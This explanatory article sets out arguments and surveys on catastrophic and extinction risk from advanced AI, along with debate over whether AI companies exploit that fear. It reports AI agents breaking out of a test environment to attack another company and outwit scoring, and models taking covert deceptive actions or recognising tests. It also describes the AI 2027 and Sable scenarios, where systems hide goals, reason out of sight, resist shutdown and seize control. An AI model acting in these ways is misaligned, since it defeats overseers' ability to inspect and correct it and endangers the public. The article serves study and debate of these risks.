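# Catastrophic risk scenarios for artificial general intelligence, and the charge of regulatory capture

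## What AGI risk means and where the concern came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Two claims about it have recurred in AI policy debates since 2023. One is that AGI, or a system on the way to it, could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or people losing the ability to correct, stop or replace the AI systems they have built. The other is that leading AI companies promote this fear because it helps them obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Whether companies profit from the fear does not determine whether it is well founded.

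### The terms

Nobody has settled how much a system must do to count as AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers who had published on AI a definition close to the one above. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already existed, while 3.9% thought it could never exist. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a 2016 survey, used a stricter standard, "high-level machine intelligence", for machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and 5.9% of the Cybernews respondents thought that this existed too.

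A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Most frontier developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can run the model and alter it. Publication matters to both claims because a developer cannot recall a published model after someone finds a dangerous use for it, and may be unable to obey a rule that assumes it still controls the model.

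Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to work out how the test was scored and to outwit it.

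### Sorting the harms by cause

The feared disasters are easier to keep apart by what would bring them about than by how bad they would be.

In some scenarios, the AI system does what its user asks, and the user intends harm. The user might be a terrorist who wants a virus, a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network, or a politician who wants to stay in office after losing an election. Defenses against misuse aim to keep such people from getting dangerous help.

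Misalignment produces a different kind of disaster, in which the people in charge want something harmless but the system does something else. Keeping bad users out would not help. The developer has to find and correct the fault, and in the worst scenarios the system has become capable or widespread enough to prevent the correction.

AI can also cause harm without anyone intending it and without any malfunction. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time because it saves money or helps them beat a competitor, and after enough of these decisions are handed over, people have little influence left. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, said that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it."

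A real disaster could mix these causes, but separating them is still useful, partly because public debate focuses on rogue machines while researchers as a group worry more about the other two. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in the Cybernews survey, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named economic and political effects, with misalignment behind both. A sample of 103 proves little by itself, but a much larger survey by the research project AI Impacts found a similar pattern. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 83% of its respondents saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and between 69% and 72% said the same of dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. These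 answers measure concern over the next thirty years, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so someone may rank fake videos first simply because they already exist.

### Catastrophe, extinction and present harms

There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a "catastrophe". The MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts about AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports their headline estimate as a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm within five years unless new safeguards arrive. In the survey, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is not very high, since a single bad hurricane can cost as much.

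Extinction is a more severe outcome. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Scripps News (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*) that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying." Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important, falls between the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that published estimates of "doom" may refer to any of these outcomes.

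The confusion has practical effects because people use figures around 10% for different outcomes. The MIT panel gave a 10% chance of a million deaths or large financial losses. The median respondent to the latest AI Impacts survey gave the same chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no date. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A reader who sees all three figures in the news could easily mistake them for agreement.

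Present harms, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, differ from all of these because people can already count them. Many researchers are also more concerned about them. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when asked an open question. That does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else.

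### From Good's machine to the statement of May 2023

The argument predates the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion; it is now usually called recursive self-improvement. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats his best-known conclusion, that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever need to make, but omits his condition that the machine stay sufficiently controllable. Klainerman (2026) includes that condition in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Most of the later worry is about whether such a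 machine could be controlled.

For decades few people pursued the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000. He first hoped to build such a machine quickly, but came to believe that one with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Around the same time, he and a colleague polled experts on when machines would reach human level. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported a median estimate of an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. It also reported that the subject concerned some people, while others ignored it or took it for science fiction.

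The best-known public expression of the concern is one sentence long. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organization's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would make it easier. Because the sentence doesn't give a mechanism, estimate a probability or propose a law, people who agreed on little else could sign it and mean different things by it.

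Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed, as NDTV notes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, also signed. Hinton had left Google that month, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal.

### Who had a commercial stake

I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom sold no AI products, and they wrote about the risk before OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Neither company can have invented the fear, but whether they make use of it now is an open question.

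AI companies may benefit from concern about AGI risk even if they are sincere about it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observes that Anthropic's attention to safety has helped it win large corporate customers, who like models that behave reliably. He reads Amodei's essay as a marketing message as much as a prophecy, but adds that this does not make Amodei insincere. In an interview summarized by SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary. But when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

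The people with something to sell do not give the highest estimates of the risk, though one might expect them to if the fear were mainly a sales device.

| Person | Tie to an AI company | Estimate of disaster | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | None; nonprofit institute | Over 95% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50%, extinction, no date | Klainerman |
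| Yoshua Bengio | None; university professor | 20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Evan Hubinger | Employee of Anthropic | Over 10%, extinction within ten years | Los Angeles Times |
| Neel Nanda | Employee of Google DeepMind | At least 10%, extinction | SMARTmania |
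| Yann LeCun | Long Meta's chief AI scientist | Under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

The table is weak evidence because *The AI Risk Spectrum* drew its list partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, the people listed were not all estimating the same outcome, and anyone who thought disaster nearly certain would be unlikely to run an AI company. It does show that some people with a commercial stake in AI give very low estimates, while others give moderate ones. A company that wants to sell AI without restrictions has its own reason to play down the danger.

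Groups outside the companies have interests too. A nonprofit that works to prevent extinction needs donors who believe extinction is possible. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses that this community is also small. Its members move between the companies and outside groups. Paul Christiano, one of its most alarmed members in the autumn of 2026, sits on OpenAI's board.

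### What AI researchers think

Surveys avoid some of this by asking people who weren't chosen for their opinions on risk. AI Impacts has run the longest series, surveying 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It collected answers for the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The central question is how likely further progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" for humanity as a whole. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). By the end of 2024, the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51%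 put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

These figures may be skewed by who was invited and who replied. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. If worried people were more likely to reply, the result is too high. Such self-selection can have a strong effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question. AI Impacts also believes that its sample contains too few researchers from frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the result.

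In the 2023 round, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction also varied with the question's wording, from 38% to 51%, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report. That spread is tolerable, but the forecasts of timing are much less stable. In the latest round, researchers put an even chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and on machines being able to do every occupation by 2098, though the two events are nearly the same. Katja Grace, who leads the project, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods, but the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents hold no firm forecast and form one on the spot.

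Grace and colleagues also found that 59% of the respondents who were pessimistic on balance gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes, so the respondents do not split cleanly into two opposing camps. Being worried does not commit researchers to one policy either. Asked in the latest round what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

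Some researchers reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." A median of 10% does not resolve her objection, because it measures what about 1,500 people believed in December 2024. Whether they had good reason to believe it depends on the argument for it.

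## The argument for loss of control, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the most detailed arguments that people could lose control of AI. Joe Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He divides the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each, so readers who reject his conclusion can say which premise they dispute.

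Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from more power over people. An APS system can fall short of AGI, because it may be bad at most other kinds of work.

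### The six premises

Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070. He gave this a 65% probability, based partly on forecasts by his colleagues and on Metaculus, a public forecasting site where the median date for the first AGI was then 2038. He wrote this in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and the latest AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers would now put the probability higher.

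He then gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Many jobs that people would pay to automate, such as running a company or a series of experiments, involve making plans and adjusting them as circumstances change. Planning might also appear as a by-product of training. He has doubts partly because, in the history of the field, people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task. A collection of narrow tools might do most of the valuable work without such planning.

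The premise about alignment is that it will be much harder to build an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways after release than to build one that will do so at some point but looks good enough to release anyway. Carlsmith gave this premise a 40% probability.

Part of the difficulty is that developers reward behavior they can measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects systems for their behavior, regardless of the goals behind it. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which favored humans who passed on their genes but still produced people who use birth control.

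A faulty goal can be harmless, as it was for the boat going in circles. Carlsmith connects faulty goals to a struggle for power through instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. An AI system with the goal of raising a company's sales and another with the goal of designing a bridge could both use more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Nobody has to build in a desire for power or survival, because a system that plans well enough can work out that both are useful.

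Simple systems already do something similar. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding, and they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. But Carlsmith points out that OpenAI was not trying to discourage this, whereas developers of powerful systems presumably would be. He treats instrumental convergence as a prediction that could be wrong, because training might produce systems that pursue bad goals without considering plans to seize power, though he suspects this would be hard to achieve.

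Someone still has to release these systems before they can do much harm. Carlsmith put a 65% probability on the claim that released APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. To explain why anyone would take the risk, he imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in exchange for food. The chimps are safe in the laboratory, but in a pandemic people would be under enormous pressure to use them, and each use would give the chimps more influence outside the laboratory. AI companies would face the same pressure, and would also fear that a less careful competitor will go first.

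This may not happen, because weaker systems are likely to fail earlier and in more obvious ways. Carlsmith calls such failures warning shots and expects a good number of them. He doubts they will be enough, because a developer who penalizes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect.

He gave a 40% chance that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would escalate until all of humanity permanently lost power. People might prevent this by recalling products, passing laws or banning some kinds of system. They have cut back nuclear power after accidents and have largely avoided human cloning. He is less hopeful if AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to learn from the early failures, or if careful developers keep losing ground to careless ones. Many competing systems could leave people without influence even if no single system took over, just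 as humans have left chimpanzees without influence although no one human rules the world.

Finally, he gave 95% to the claim that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The other 5% allows for the machines creating a good future themselves.

### From six probabilities to one

Each of Carlsmith's figures assumes that the premises before it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six hold.

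| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
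| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures there for the individual premises.

The result depends heavily on the premises that people know least about. If the probabilities that alignment is much harder and that harm grows into disempowerment both rise from 40% to 80%, the total rises from 5% to just over 20%. If both fall to 10%, the total falls to 0.3%. Someone who now considers the premises about feasibility and incentives certain, and changes nothing else, gets just under 10%.

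When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that the people he discussed the subject with most, including friends and colleagues, mostly shared the concern already. The 5% is therefore best read as a summary of one careful person's judgments rather than a measurement.

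### The objection to multiplying

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the figure is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he mentions the "multi-stage fallacy", the errors that can arise when someone splits a prediction into many steps and multiplies their probabilities. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, which should change their estimates of the later ones. The disaster might also happen without one of the steps.

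Carlsmith had listed these problems himself. To test for them, he rewrote the argument with only three premises: that APS systems are feasible (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and that unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product was again about 5%. The check was not independent, because he already knew the longer version and its result. But in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things have to be true.

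*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related complaint. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for humanity to meet disaster. The reviewer suspects that this framing leads people to lower estimates of risk, and would rather ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely. But if safety also requires many things to go right, people's reluctance to call any of them nearly certain will push the estimate of risk up, so neither framing is neutral.

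The number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement, though, because Soares put his own figures on the three-premise version. He gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares and Carlsmith differ least about timing. Putting Soares's 85% into Carlsmith's calculation raises the total only from 4.6% to 6%. They differ most about the last premise, whether people could stop dangerous systems already in use. Changing only that figure to Soares's 95% raises Carlsmith's total to almost 22%.

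### From capability to power

Soares expects that they could not, because he thinks good enough reasoning is nearly all it takes to gain overwhelming power. In his view, a sufficiently capable system with an internet connection could earn money, hire people to do laboratory work, and end up with microscopic machines able to kill everyone at once. He also expects abilities to increase in jumps. He writes that he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

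Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing, but he replied that technologies such as aircraft started out poor and improved. He also noted that a sudden takeover is harder to describe without invoking nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability. In his report he stresses that a system can outperform the best individual and still lose to large human organizations, especially ones with their own AI tools.

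Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put much more emphasis on the difference between capability and power in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". A system's capability is what it can do, while its power depends on what people let it control. By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society a great deal but left people in charge. They expect organizations to take decades to rebuild their work around AI, and to be especially slow where mistakes could do serious harm. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so a machine that followed its instructions in absurd and destructive ways would fail long before it controlled anything important.

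This reply works well against stories about a clumsy machine with too much authority, but less well against a system that hides its goals. Carlsmith worries that such a system would pass every trial and behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk. Slow adoption also limits only the power that people hand over. A system that is good at hacking can take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, although breaking into one company is very far from controlling a society. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, that would mainly lower Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, because people would have more time to notice and correct failures.

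That time would shrink if AI systems began designing their own successors. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that this would lead to explosive progress. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", he argues that research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that a shortage of any one input can hold up the whole process. The companies are more confident. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, and that the current generation may be only one or two years away from building the next by itself. Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast, and faster coding need not speed up the rest of the research.

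Thorstad's objection weakens Soares's argument more than Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith explicitly does not assume runaway self-improvement. He thinks serious risk could build up gradually through many systems controlled by many different actors. But he also thinks very fast progress would make correction much harder, so here too the dispute is more about how large the risk is than whether it exists.

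### How far instrumental convergence goes

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) also disputes the link between bad goals and power-seeking. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but denies that this tells us what an agent will do, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Carlsmith's conclusion requires much more than a general liking for power. The systems would have to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get what they want.

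Carlsmith argues instead that people seem restrained partly because power is hard for them to get, and that a system with far greater abilities might get it easily. Most people never try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably not pay off, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This is consistent with Thorstad's bank example, since picking up a check hurts nobody. The risk depends on whether AI systems will have scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and whether those scruples will hold when the prize is large and easy to get.

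Thorstad sees no good argument that they will lack them. He grants that training gives systems some odd goals. One program learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But he points out that examples like this come from very simple programs. A modern language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

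That is weak evidence of safety. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand very well what people want, and he thinks the hard part is getting them to pursue it. A system with dangerous goals would have good reason to answer as GPT-4o did, since, as Thorstad himself notes, it would gain nothing by announcing its plans. Still, those who predict disaster have to show that the faults will be extreme. In Thorstad's example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not need to disempower anyone.

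Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that treats power as the ability to reach valuable states. They set out to show that, for most possible ways of scoring outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish what the larger argument requires either, since keeping one's own options open is much milder than taking away everyone else's.

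### Amodei's version

Amodei shares some of Thorstad's doubts but is still worried. Models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests, so he rejects the idea that AI systems can no more develop dangerous impulses than robot vacuum cleaners can. He also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power and destroy humanity as a result. He calls this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof.

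His main complaint is that it assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a wide range of humanlike motives and characters. Amodei thinks later training seems to select among these characters more than it gives the model a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods purely from the intended result.

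Amodei is worried by how unpredictable training is. It produces many strange behaviors, and some of them will be persistent and destructive. A model might rebel because it was trained on so many stories in which AI rebels. It might conclude that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals, or that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might simply develop a violent or paranoid personality. Power-seeking could also emerge as a character trait instead of a calculated strategy. Amodei says that one can see the danger in combining high intelligence with poor control without knowing which of these will happen.

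This version is easier to accept because it assumes less, but it also explains less. Carlsmith concentrated on power-seeking because a system that isn't trying to gain or keep power will not resist when people step in to stop it, so the harm it does is easier to contain. A model that thinks it is in a video game is a danger to humanity only if it is also capable and determined enough to defeat the people trying to switch it off. Amodei can answer that models need to stay focused for longer and longer to do useful work, and that a strange idea could persist just as long. But he still needs something like Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment, which does not follow from the unpredictability of training.

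Critics who think Amodei underestimates the danger accused him of attacking a caricature. They replied that power is useful for almost any mixture of goals, so it makes no difference whether a system has one goal or a hundred. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence that pursued both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that pursued only paperclips. Carlsmith's report supports part of this complaint. He explicitly says he does not assume a system's goals are simple, constant or easy to write down, and he put the risk at 5%, far from inevitable.

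But Amodei was criticizing people who call disaster inevitable, and Yudkowsky, who puts its probability at over 95%, comes close to that. Imagining an AI that wants to make staples as well as paperclips doesn't answer Amodei's point or Thorstad's either, because both are talking about motives that restrain one another, as a dislike of hurting people restrains the wish for money. Critics who expect such restraints to disappear in a superintelligence are predicting how machines that do not exist yet will behave.

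Their better objection is that Amodei bases his picture of humanlike characters on current models, while very different methods might produce later systems, particularly if AI takes over the research. He thinks AI could take over the research within a year or two, which would leave little time to find out whether his picture still fits.

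## Two takeover scenarios: AI 2027 and Sable

Carlsmith's six premises list what would have to be true for people to lose control of AI, while two stories published in 2025 describe how it could happen, event by event. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose middle part follows a fictional AI named Sable. An AI kills humanity in both stories, although AI 2027 has a second ending in which people survive. The stories depend on quite different assumptions.

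### From automated coding to Agent-4

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research. The scenario measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier", which compares how fast the company improves its algorithms with and without AI help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, meaning that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

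In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which can do any coding job the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its AI research speeds up to only 4 times the normal pace, because experiments still take time and computing power, and Agent-3 is poor at judging which ones are worth running. Later training improves that judgment. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and research reaches about 50 times the normal pace, or roughly a year of progress every week.

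Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain wants honest systems, but it mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few narrow fields its trainers can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. As a result, Agent-4 wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It is also hard to inspect, because OpenBrain's models no longer reason in written English. They pass long lists of numbers from one step of their thinking to the next, a format AI 2027 calls "neuralese".

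OpenBrain's safety team nevertheless finds inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, but a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, has stolen an earlier model and is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the government sets up a joint committee with the company, and the committee votes on what to do.

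### One vote, two endings

In the first ending written for AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. Agent-5 then gains power mainly by giving officials excellent advice, until they can hardly work without it. AI 2027 doesn't assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and says the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

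An arms race with China gives Agent-5 factories and robots. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one that is supposed to serve both, but the AIs have designed it to serve themselves. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in the way of its expansion and kills them with biological weapons.

In the AI 2027 slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another and shut it down. The company returns to models that reason in English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can read what it is planning. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. The researchers try a series of training methods, reading the model's reasoning to see how each one changed its goals. By January 2028 they have produced Safer-2, which has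 the goals they intended.

Superintelligence still arrives in this version of AI 2027, in April 2028. Researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests. The authors say they don't recommend this course, which also leaves a small committee with enormous power.

The hardest part of AI 2027 to accept is the period between March and December 2027, when AI goes from matching the best programmers to far surpassing people at every kind of intellectual work. AI 2027 says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, and that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. If it took five years, people would have much longer to gather evidence against Agent-4 before a successor could exploit anyone's hesitation. The hopeful ending is also hard to accept, because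 researchers would have to get alignment right within about three months of the vote.

### Sable

Sable belongs to a company called Galvanic. It has a long-term memory like a person's, reasons mostly in something other than English, and becomes more capable when it runs on more chips at once. Before releasing it, Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved math problems. Training has left Sable with strange preferences that nobody chose. During the night it works out that it could satisfy them better with more resources and less supervision, and that it should keep this to itself.

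Galvanic notices nothing and puts Sable on sale. Sable escapes the company's control, acquires money and computers, and recruits people, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI. It avoids building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its preferences, which is the problem Galvanic failed to solve with Sable. But it also fears that another company will build a rival. It causes a pandemic that gives huge numbers of people cancer, and desperate governments give it more computing power to find treatments while robots replace the missing workers. Eventually Sable makes itself far more intelligent without changing what it wants, and humanity dies as Sable takes over the planet's resources.

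The first night of the Sable scenario is the hardest part to accept. AI 2027 assumes that people see a warning and carry on regardless, which they often do, but the Sable scenario assumes there is no warning. Sable's abilities have to jump so suddenly that no weaker version has revealed the danger, and its first serious attempt at deception has to succeed. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, complained in his review of the book that the new technique behind the jump felt like a plot device.

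Soares expects AI abilities to arrive in jumps, so the night in the Sable scenario is consistent with his wider argument. Anyone who expects warning shots, as Carlsmith does, will find it much less likely. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 favors Carlsmith's view, since people could see and investigate the failure.

### Deception in experiments

Both scenarios depend on an AI that behaves well while people are checking and differently afterwards. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research published an experiment on a milder version of this. They used 26 kinds of test to look for "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. After the researchers trained both models to read and reason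 about rules against such behavior, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

This result is encouraging, but the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested, and the researchers found that this suspicion made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models' suspicion.

Models are also fairly good at recognizing when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The models were from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are probably no worse at this.

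These results make one step in AI 2027 more believable, that Agent-4 could pass its tests without being safe. They are much weaker evidence that a model would have long-term ambitions. Hiding a mistake in one task doesn't show that a model has any plan beyond that task, let alone a plan to take over a company.

The OpenAI and Apollo researchers also relied on being able to read the models' reasoning, an ability that people lose in both stories. AI 2027 said in 2025 that, as far as its authors knew, no leading company had yet put neuralese into its best models. It forecast that doing so would become worthwhile by April 2027. It concedes that the story "would be importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English.

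### How much AI speeds up AI research

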